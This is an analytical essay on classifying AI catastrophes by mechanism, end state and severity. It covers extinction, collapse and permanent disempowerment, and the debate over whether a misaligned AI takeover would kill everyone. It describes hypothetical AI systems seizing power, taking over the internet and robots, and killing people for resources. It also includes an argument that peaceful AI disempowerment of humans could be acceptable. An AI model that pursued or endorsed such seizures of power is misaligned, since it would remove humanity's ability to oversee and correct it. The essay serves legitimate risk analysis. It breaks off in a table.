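# Mechanisms of Harm, End States and Severity in the Classification of AI Catastrophes

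## What do mechanism, end state and severity mean?

Researchers, forecasters and lawmakers classify the disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause in different ways. Some go by what does the damage, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems seizing power. Others go by what remains afterwards, which might be nobody at all, a ruined civilisation, or a living population with no say over its own future. Others go by the number of deaths. All three approaches are reasonable, but each describes a different aspect of a catastrophe, as an everyday accident shows.

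A fall from a ladder is a way of getting hurt, and it can end in a bruise or in death. Socias, Chaumont Menéndez and colleagues (2014), in *Occupational Ladder Fall Injuries*, counted 113 deaths from ladder falls at work in the United States in 2011, and an estimated 34,000 injuries treated in emergency departments. Hospitals admitted 14% of those patients and sent the rest home. Knowing the height of a fall isn't enough to tell whether it was fatal. Among the cases with a recorded height, 6 to 10 feet was the most common range for both nonfatal injuries (50%) and deaths (28%).

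### Five terms, and one AI scenario

An **initiating failure** starts the process. For the ladder, it might be soft ground under one foot. For AI, it might be a system that pursues goals its developers never intended, a person who deliberately misuses a system, or a company that deploys one carelessly.

The **mechanism of harm** is the process that causes the damage, such as a fall, a pandemic or a seizure of power. The **end state** is the condition people end up in. For a catastrophe that affects all of humanity, the relevant end states are extinction, permanent collapse, permanent disempowerment and recovery.

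**Severity** is the size of the loss, in deaths, money or lost future value. It varies within a single mechanism. Patients in *Long term impact of ladder-related injuries as measured by the AQoL instrument* scored from 0 to 25 on an injury scale where anything above 15 means major trauma. Severity also varies within a single end state, since two workers can both recover fully even though one suffered far more than the other. **Recoverability** is whether people can reverse the loss, and how long that takes.

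A scenario in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) illustrates how the five terms apply to AI. People and institutions hand consequential decisions to automated systems, one after another, because the systems look more capable, efficient or reliable. Each handover may be sensible, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course, until officials still have formal authority but no real influence.

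| Term | Fall from a ladder | Decisions handed to AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | One foot of the ladder stands on soft ground | Institutions adopt AI systems without keeping a way back |
| Mechanism of harm | The fall | Influence drains away from people, decision by decision |
| End state | Recovery, disability or death | Permanent disempowerment if nobody can take the decisions back, otherwise recovery |
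| Severity | From a bruise to a lost life | Perhaps no deaths at all; the loss is humanity's say over its future |
| Recoverability | A broken wrist heals in weeks, a severed spinal cord does not | Depends on whether people keep the skills, institutions and alternatives they would need |

The end state in the last column follows only if nobody can reverse the delegation, and most of the argument depends on that condition. People often delegate decisions and keep the power to change their minds. Somebody who shows that decisions are passing to machines has shown a mechanism, but still has to explain why nobody could reverse the change.

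### Risk as three questions

Keeping the process apart from the result is an old habit in engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. Leave out the probability and what remains, the scenario with its damage, is what they call a hazard. Their own example is the ocean. It is the same hazard for everyone, but a person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk and a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. The ship is a safeguard.

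Many people shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, still gives that version before the more general one. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading, because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a common mishap. In an invented example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people and the certain death of 8,000 people both come to 8,000 expected deaths, but hardly anyone thinks these are the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to show the full range of scenarios as a curve. The analyst ranks the scenarios by damage, then adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging, so that each point on the curve gives the chance of at least that much damage.

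The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, repeats the three questions in its glossary of risk terms. The glossary also distinguishes a hazard from the event that starts an accident. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard. For a mild earthquake, the starting event is typically that operators shut the plant down by hand, while for a stronger one analysts typically assume that the plant loses its outside power supply. But the same glossary defines a class of accidents as a group with "similar characteristics or end states", which allows two kinds of group. This is harmless among engineers who know which kind is meant, but it would be more likely to cause confusion in a public argument about whether AI could kill everyone.

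Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies a similar scheme to AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is "mass injury and loss of lives". This consequence is a severity, and society might or might not recover from it. A series of barriers also separates mass death from extinction. Elsewhere, Chin does make this distinction, defining catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread harm, such as several million deaths, and existential risk as the subset that threatens humanity's long-term potential.

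End states have to share the third element of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet with severity, and they fit it badly. Kaplan and Garrick's ranking works when damage runs along one scale, such as deaths or money. They also allow for several kinds of damage at once, such as lives and property. But an analyst who records only lives and property will not have recorded whether anyone can undo the loss, so recoverability needs its own entry.

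### Three endpoints that can overlap

Sienicki and Sienicki name three extreme endpoints:

- **Human extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that kills billions falls short of this if anyone survives, and so does one that leaves survivors who can no longer have children, at least until the last of them dies.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse.** Humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Rebuilding need not mean restoring today's institutions or technology.
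- **Permanent human disempowerment.** Humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic means of getting it back. People may be alive, and even prosperous.

The three end states can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future along three dimensions: whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity they have, and how much real influence they have. Each end state is a permanent failure on one dimension, and a future can fail on two or all three. Human extinction, for example, also ends human influence. A society might also collapse, rebuild its cities and factories over several centuries, and never regain control from the AI systems that took over in the meantime. That would be a recoverable collapse combined with permanent disempowerment.

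Kaplan and Garrick warned that scenario categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event is counted twice. The three endpoints overlap as they stand, so before adding up their probabilities, an analyst must assign each overlapping future to one endpoint. For instance, futures in which humanity dies out could count only as extinction, and disempowerment could cover only futures in which people are still alive.

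A snapshot of a future also cannot show that a loss is permanent. Two societies could have the same number of survivors and the same wrecked power grid, but one could recover in fifty years because it kept its engineers, libraries and working governments, while the other never recovers.

### Two difficulties with the word "catastrophe"

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys ways to define an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Two of the problems she discusses bear on the difference between mechanisms and end states.

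One question is whether the catastrophe is the event or what the event leads to. Suppose we define an existential catastrophe as any event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Suppose also that someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes which people are later born. A century later, this unforeseeably leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. By this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but not obviously harmful, since nobody would have had reason to spend money preventing it.

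Greaves leans towards asking how far an event lowers the *expected* value of the future, meaning the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Counting only the harm within the event itself works for ordinary disasters. The deaths in the Boxing Day Tsunami, for example, are part of what people mean by the name. It fails for existential catastrophes because nearly all of the loss comes afterwards, over the whole future that humanity would otherwise have had. It would therefore exclude early extinction and permanent dictatorship, which the concept is meant to cover.

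The other difficulty is permanence. If a dictatorship used AI to take over the world and looked certain to last, nobody could know a month later that it would. So if a takeover is an existential catastrophe only when the loss proves permanent, nobody can be sure at the time that one has happened.

Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. If we judge the takeover by how things turn out, there is about a 99% probability that it is an existential catastrophe. An expected-value definition makes it one from the first day, even if rebels eventually win. Another option is to define humanity's potential as the best future still open to it. On that definition the takeover barely reduces humanity's potential, because the good future is still possible, though very unlikely.

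She also describes the reverse case, in which a dictatorship is unshakeable but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else keeps a rational hope of freedom for the rest of human history. The catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the secret came out, the news would be evidence of that catastrophe, not a second one. But if an event counts as a catastrophe whenever *learning* of it makes the future look much worse, the discovery counts too. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for.

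An end state, unlike a takeover, has no date that people alive at the time could identify. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a sensible rule for this problem. An analyst who has measured failure to recover by some year should report exactly that, and should call a loss irreversible only with an explanation of why recovery is no longer possible. People use "loss of control" for both a process and the condition it leaves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets a harder test by reserving "Strict" loss of control for harm from which no later action could bring recovery. On Greaves's argument, people living under an irrecoverable dictatorship could not be certain that it was irrecoverable.

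### Why severity is not the end state

The end states, which range from recovery to extinction, don't form a simple scale of badness, and they don't track the number of deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large and healthy population could remain permanently disempowered, while a catastrophe with an extraordinary death toll could leave survivors with a workable path to recovery. The second outcome is far worse when measured by deaths, but the first may be worse when measured by what humanity permanently loses.

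Severity also varies enormously within one end state. In Greaves's secret dictatorship, life is permanently grim for the vast majority. In the delegation scenario, people might be well fed and secure, and their only complaint might be that their choices no longer influence what happens. Nearly everyone in both worlds has permanently lost influence, but the second world is clearly a better place to live. (Because the dictators are human, whether *humanity* is disempowered in the first world depends on whether a handful of people holding all the power counts as humanity keeping it.)

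A catastrophe can also be very severe without leading to a permanent end state. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment. The sadist then dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could match that of human extinction. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the definition requires permanence. Greaves thinks there is a reasonable case for requiring it, since the dangers people actually worry about are lasting.

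Humanity could lose control of its future and still be rich and contented. This kind of disempowerment may be a fairly small loss if what matters is how well people's lives go, but it is a great loss if self-government matters for its own sake, or if people without power have no protection once the systems in charge change course. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling this outcome existential involves "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter". Two people can therefore agree on the mechanism and the end state but disagree widely about severity.

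## Can one mechanism have several end states, and one end state several mechanisms?

One mechanism can have several end states, and one end state can have several mechanisms. A pandemic can end in containment or human extinction, depending on how well people respond. Permanent disempowerment could follow an AI takeover, a slow transfer of work and decisions to machines, or a coup by a few people using AI.

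### One pandemic, several endings

Suppose someone who wants to kill a great many people gets help from an AI system, and a pandemic follows. The AI system needs no goals of its own, since it may do exactly what the user asks. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the AI's contribution as uplift, the capability a person gains over a comparable person who has only conventional tools and information. They point out that doing better on an information task doesn't establish success in a laboratory, so even this first step needs its own evidence. If we assume the AI did provide uplift, what happens next?

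Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route from a hazard to a permanent loss as a chain. A hazardous process starts, has effects in the real world and spreads widely. Attempts to stop it fail, and a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows. Then preservation or recovery fails as well. Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. Anyone who argues for extinction has to explain why four barriers would all give way, and for a pandemic the barriers are fairly concrete:

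- **Intervention:** health services notice the outbreak, isolate the sick and produce vaccines or treatments in time.
- **Survival:** some people live because they are immune, recover from the infection or never meet it.
- **Adaptation:** the survivors can feed themselves and raise children without the supply chains they used to rely on.
- **Preservation or recovery:** enough knowledge, equipment and organisation lasts for societies to rebuild.

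| Outcome of the same pandemic | Intervention | Survival and adaptation | Recovery | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Works | Most people never face the disease | Little to rebuild | Recovery |
| Mass death, then rebuilding | Fails | Hold | Works, perhaps over generations | Recovery |
| Lasting ruin | Fails | Hold | Fails for good | Permanent collapse |
| Nobody left | Fails | Fail | Nobody remains to rebuild | Extinction |

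A catastrophe that is contained and one that causes mass death before society rebuilds have the same end state, though the second may kill billions more people. Rebuilding and lasting ruin differ only in whether the last barrier holds.

A pandemic that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, so extinction takes much more than a very deadly disease. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone wouldn't be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he considers pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. He still thinks it highly unlikely that AI will cause extinction.

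People live in scattered places and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so an argument that runs from mass death to extinction must also explain how the survivors die out. A second pathogen might kill them, or an enemy might hunt them down. The remaining groups might also be too small and too far apart to keep going, in which case they survive the disease but die out decades later because adaptation fails. So the barriers need not fail in a fixed order, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that stages can overlap or be skipped.

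The table also leaves out disempowerment as a possible end state of the pandemic. If governments respond by handing rationing, policing and medical supply to AI systems, and nobody ever manages to take those decisions back, humans are disempowered even though the population recovers.

Barriers can also fail together. If the disease kills or sickens the people who run the telephone network, emergency services can't coordinate, repairs take longer, and the network stays down. A country might still have doctors, fuel and vaccines but be unable to get them where they are needed. Three barriers that depend on the same network offer much less protection than three independent ones.

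Sienicki and Sienicki turn the last part of the chain into a probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe and E any of their three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment). Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers futures in which people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe first. In an invented example with 1,000 equally likely futures, an AI-assisted pandemic becomes a catastrophe in 100, and humanity fully recovers in 90 of those, so Q is 0.9. In another 20 futures, disempowerment occurs without a catastrophe. The probability of a permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02, or 3%.

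Now suppose better vaccines prevent 80 of the 100 pandemics, 76 of them recoverable and 4 not. Humanity recovers from 14 of the remaining 20. Q falls from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the vaccines avert four permanent losses and reduce the total risk to 2.6%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a safeguard can lower the odds of recovery from the remaining catastrophes simply by removing those that are easier to recover from.

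### Five ways to kill nearly everyone

It is also possible to start from the end state and ask what could have led to it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for omnicide, their word for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They wrote the paper to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" Their first question is whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths. If it did, they ask who held that intent. This gives five categories, each with a story:

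- **Nobody intended to kill.** Robots gain legal rights and become the main workers, consumers and voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve.
- **States.** Governments write "red lines" into the software of enormous drone fleets. One border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and the fighting grows into a global war.
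- **Institutions.** Robotics companies that can build and defend themselves go to war with governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
- **Individuals.** Small groups that want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until it works, and then carry it out.
- **AI systems.** An AI system that runs social media content gets hold of a more general one, and together they take over the internet and many of the world's robots. They win a war with the help of human supporters. Later, once they no longer need people to run the economy, they use the living world, humans included, as raw material.

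These categories describe the initiating failure more than the mechanism. The pathogen in the third story could also have come from a state, a small group or an AI system, which would change the category but not the pandemic. Anyone looking for safeguards that would stop a pathogen therefore has to look across several of the five categories.

Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive. For killings, that is nearly true by definition, since either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intent has to belong to someone or something. But the categories don't cover every extinction. As Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge, they leave out infertility and falling birth rates, which could end humanity without anyone being killed. The categories also include events that kill *almost* everyone, and some of these wouldn't be extinctions because the survivors could rebuild.

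The categories can also overlap. For example, a government might order an AI-run army to destroy an enemy, and the AI system might use the war to carry out its own plan to kill everybody. Both the state and the AI system intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman take the categories in order and use the first that fits, so this future counts under states. The rule prevents double counting, but it leaves the AI category with only the cases that fit no earlier category, so the category's size doesn't show how often an AI system's intentions play a part.

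A scenario's classification depends on how intent is defined as well as on the order of the categories. In a footnote, Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person and kills a bystander instead is still a murderer. If a state or company sets out to kill only its enemies and nearly everyone dies as a result, they classify the omnicide as intentional. In the middle of their own AI story, people who accept the new AI government fight a war with people who reject it, and both sides mean to kill. The story could be read either way on whether this war led to the final extermination. If it did, the first-match rule arguably moves the whole story into one of the human categories, and if the war was incidental, the story stays where it is.

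### Three routes to permanent disempowerment

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* mentions three forms that disempowerment by AI could take. AI systems might actively seize power. A group of humans might use AI to seize power from everyone else. Or AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and can no longer meaningfully shape events.

**AI systems seize power.** Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives four premises for this route. First, by 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity. Second, if it is possible, incentives and coordination problems mean that somebody will do it. Third, some powerful systems will be misaligned, because aligning AI with its designers' goals looks like a hard technical problem and many actors might build such systems. Fourth, these misaligned systems will try to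 disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals. Dung concludes that if they can and they try, they will succeed.

Each premise is open to challenge, and the last step is weaker than it looks, because other AI systems might be able to stop the ones that try. Bales raises a different problem. Much of the discussion has tried to establish that AI systems might seize vast power, but these arguments also need to show that humanity would lose power as a result. Power isn't always a fixed quantity. An AI system could come to control a huge new industry, for instance, while people went on running their countries much as before.

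**People become unnecessary.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires no sudden jump in capability and no plot by AI systems. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it lives on taxes from AI companies instead, that reason weakens.

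A firm that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them would have more money to influence politics and culture. Each loss makes the next harder to resist. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, since every system could be doing what its owner wants.

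*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the idea as distinct and worth considering but finds the economic argument unconvincing as it stands. Even if human labour became worthless, a small fraction of people would by default still own capital and earn a large income from it. This is a fair objection to the claim that *humanity* would lose its economic power, but it is less reassuring for everyone who owns no capital. It also suggests that gradual disempowerment could end with a few rich people in charge.

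**A small group seizes power with AI.** Overthrowing a government today takes soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that protection. *AI enabled coups* concerns this possibility. The AI systems may work exactly as the plotters want, but people outside the group would lose much the same influence as under an AI takeover.

| | AI systems seize power | People become unnecessary | A small group seizes power |
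|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans it | AI systems | Nobody | The plotters |
| Must AI systems defy their operators? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides afterwards | AI systems | Firms and governments that no longer need people, perhaps with a few owners | The plotters, while they control their AI |
| Why it might last | The systems can defeat attempts to remove them | Anyone who went back to human workers and managers would fall behind | Soldiers and officials who might have rebelled have gone |

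The same mechanisms can also lead to other end states. An AI takeover might or might not kill everyone. Kulveit and his co-authors think the gradual route could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes substantial resources that a machine economy might use for other things. Critch and Tsimerman's story of robots, solar panels and starvation is much the same process carried further. A dictatorship created by a coup could fall after a year, and the end state would then be recovery.

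### Barnett's objection

The abstract of Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives human extinction as an example of "permanent disempowerment of humanity". Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this breadth in a discussion of the paper. He distinguished a future in which people lose power but live comfortably from one in which their lives go badly. He thinks the first is acceptable and more or less what AI will bring by default, and that the second is much worse and less likely. An argument that establishes only "disempowerment" is consistent with both. Barnett called this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then acting as if one had proved a bolder one.

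In a January 2025 comment under Kulveit's post, he went further and argued that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Hardly anyone regrets this now, partly because individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and partly because the change helped everybody else. AI systems might likewise gain power while people grew richer by trading with them. He added that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains count too.

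Other participants asked what people would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live off land, businesses and shares, just as retired people live comfortably without working because they have savings, investments and government support. Barnett added that the law would protect humans, as it now protects each individual from everybody else, who could easily overpower any one person. One participant replied that chimpanzees could hardly have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. Someone also asked whether AI systems would not eventually own almost everything if they invest better than people do.

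Barnett is right that the word "disempowerment" does not imply misery, so anyone who infers misery from humans' loss of influence needs a further argument. His case that comfortable disempowerment would last is weaker. The law protects pensioners today in a society where judges, police officers and voters are all human, and most of them expect to grow old. Permanently disempowered people would depend on rules that they could no longer enforce or change.

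The breadth of the word can also mislead in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that AI will lead to human extinction. *Levels of Doom* suggests that many of his arguments still hold if some AI systems care about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form. People would then survive, at least for a while, but without power. So a critic who shows only that AI systems would probably spare us hasn't answered the argument that they would disempower us. How much that matters depends on how bad disempowerment is, which Barnett disputes.

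### When two mechanisms share one result

So far, each route to the end state has been separate. Real events may be less tidy, and there are two ways a result can have more than one cause.

In the first case, each cause is necessary. A commenter on *AI enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI systems to take power and couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check. Suppose this happens and the AI systems keep the power they were told to seize. The event is then both a coup and an AI takeover. Without the plotters, the systems would never have commanded an army, and if the systems had been obedient, the result would have been a human dictatorship.

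In the second case, each cause is sufficient on its own. Suppose a pandemic kills the last human in March, while a fully automated war that would have killed everybody by June is already under way. Stopping only one of them would not have prevented extinction. The usual test for a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. That test plainly fails here, because it implies that neither the pandemic nor the war caused the extinction. The pandemic did end humanity first, but a vaccine would not have saved anyone for more than a few months.

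It makes little sense to ask what share of the risk belongs to each mechanism, because more than one mechanism can contribute to the same outcome. Suppose 12 of 1,000 hypothetical futures end in permanent disempowerment. Of those 12, a coup is the only cause in 4, an AI takeover is the only cause in 3, and both are involved in the other 5.

| | Disempowerment averted if nobody attempts a coup | Disempowerment averted if no AI system is misaligned | Sum of the two | Averted by doing both |
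|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the 5 shared futures, both causes were needed | 9 | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| In the 5 shared futures, either cause was enough | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The two shares add up to more than the whole in one case and less in the other because the 5 shared futures do not belong to just one mechanism.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate two ways in which several systems can fail at once. A failure can spread from one system to another, as when a power cut stops the water pumps, or a shared weakness can bring down several systems separately, as when a power company and a hospital use the same faulty AI model. If the power company and the hospital fail on the same day, you can't tell from the timing alone which has happened. The difference matters because a backup generator would protect the hospital from a power cut but not from the faulty model. Either kind of failure might be manageable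 alone but disastrous during a pandemic, when the people who would normally fix it are ill.

An analyst who still wants a tidy list can give a combination its own entry, such as "coup that AI systems turn into a takeover", or put the mechanisms in a fixed order, as Critch and Tsimerman do. A separate entry records that there were two causes and two chances to prevent the outcome. A fixed order is simpler, but it overstates the importance of the first mechanism in the list and understates that of the ones below it.

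## If misaligned AI takes over, does everyone die?

A takeover by misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone, although some of the people who have thought longest about the question are nearly sure it would. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who together published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die.

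Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned systems seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with people that the systems mostly honour. His 25% is the chance of one end state, extinction, given that mechanism. For example, someone who thinks a takeover has a 20% chance would put the risk of extinction by this route at 5% (20% × 25%).

### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

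In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a powerful AI completely indifferent to people would still kill us if more resources helped it reach its goals, although many people expect it to leave humanity alone because it would have no particular reason to harm us. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he said that "we die as a side effect". Living things store energy that the AI could use. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun offers far more in total, but the AI could use both, and it would take anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect. It could also kill everyone indirectly by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave the Earth to freeze.

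Soares also thinks people would be a threat to the AI. If humanity has just built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, it could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The AI could watch everybody all the time to prevent this, but Soares thinks it would be much easier to get rid of us. Either the threat of rivals or the desire for the Sun's energy would be enough reason on its own.

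On this view, trade wouldn't save us, because an AI that could turn our atoms into a better trading partner would have no reason to trade with us. Similarly, the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are here because some people like them.

Others hope that a misaligned AI would spare us because the solar system is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI wouldn't spare us just because it easily could. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors and lose almost no energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. If an AI did want to keep us alive, the size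 of the solar system would hardly matter, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

So the argument depends on whether the AI would care about us at all. Soares accepts this in the comments on his post, where he says he was only explaining what an indifferent AI would do. He and Yudkowsky supply the missing premise in *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online companion to the book, where one of their central points is that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

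Their reason is that training gives an AI drives that match its developers' wishes only under the conditions of training. Soares compares this to human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the same taste led their descendants to invent Oreos once they could make food to suit it. An AI that seems helpful today might pursue something quite different once it is powerful enough to have more options.

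*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book's case lacks evidence. Soares agrees that the helpfulness of today's AI is no evidence either way, since he would expect it whether or not the AI really cared about people. He puts more weight on cases where AI systems behave badly despite their makers' efforts, such as encouraging psychotic users' delusions even though the same systems say, if asked, that they shouldn't. These cases support the claim that AI systems can end up with unintended drives, but it's a much stronger claim that none of those drives would include any concern for human survival.

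### Why a tiny amount of concern might be enough

Greenblatt agrees with much of this. He thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. That growth might, for example, boil the oceans or use up the planet as raw material.

But he thinks the AI would need very little motive to prevent this. People could live in shelters while the AI industrialised the planet. Moving them there would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would probably reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Protecting the Earth's environment would take a larger share, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might take only a trillionth.

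Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in reply to Soares's post. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping the environment and respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. Christiano thinks there are many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it, although he adds that it might also slightly dislike us.

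The AI might also keep humans alive in case it one day meets aliens who would reward it for doing so. Some philosophers and AI researchers take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict how the other reasons. Soares calls some of the reasoning behind this "mumbojumbo".

Greenblatt relies quite heavily on acausal trade. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AI systems would care enough to keep humans alive for their own reasons at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive to do so at about 75%, as long as they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

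### When it wouldn't be enough

Greenblatt gives three main reasons why an AI with a small motive to save us might let us die anyway:

- **Impatience.** The AI might care so much about the near future that a month's delay is a serious loss. However, an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make deals with people.
- **Competition.** Several AI systems might be racing each other to expand. A delay of a few days costs a whole society almost nothing, but it could cost one competitor a large share of the resources. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
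- **Neglect.** The AI might never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work.

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made a more basic objection. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples are worth 5 cents, you don't spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples; you just buy peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having humans around might still prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting for us, since even a billionth of the universe is an enormous amount of stuff.

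Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a billionth of its resources however much it could achieve with them. Humans often care in this way. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This is a good answer to the claim that his kind of caring is incoherent, but it doesn't show which kind an AI would have, and his estimate requires his kind to be fairly likely.

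Soares and Yudkowsky also object that an AI caring a little about humans could go badly wrong. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online companion to their book, they point out that even people who love nature might edit out agonising parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit us too. It might grant people's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put digitised brains in a simulation where the first few to master the environment become permanent dictators.

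These examples, which the two describe as illustrations and not predictions, are a good argument against expecting a wonderful future but a weaker one for expecting extinction. Everyone clearly dies only in the wish-granting example. In the other two examples, people, or at least digital copies of them, still exist but have no control over their future.

### How Greenblatt gets to 25% and 50%

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and his numbers are guesses, but he gives enough of them for readers to follow the calculation. He considers three ways people might die.

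He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction. He starts with an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that impatience, competition or something similar makes that motive insufficient. This gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive is enough, which he rounds to 70%. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72% (0.85 × 0.85) and leaves a 28% chance that a large fraction of people die. He lowers this to 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid expansion at all.

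He then estimates expected deaths by adding 15 percentage points for extinction, about 7 for cases where a large fraction of people die, and about 7 for cases where a smaller fraction die, which totals about 30%.

**A desire to harm people.** An AI might want to kill people or do something just as bad to them. Its training data is full of material about humans, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. It might also threaten people to put pressure on someone who cares about them. Greenblatt puts the chance of many deaths from these causes at 8%, and of extinction at 4%.

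**The takeover itself.** Killing people could make it easier for an AI to seize or keep power, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thinks weaker AI systems would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to win without doing so.

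| Cause | Extinction | Expected deaths, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| A desire to harm people | 4% | A small addition |
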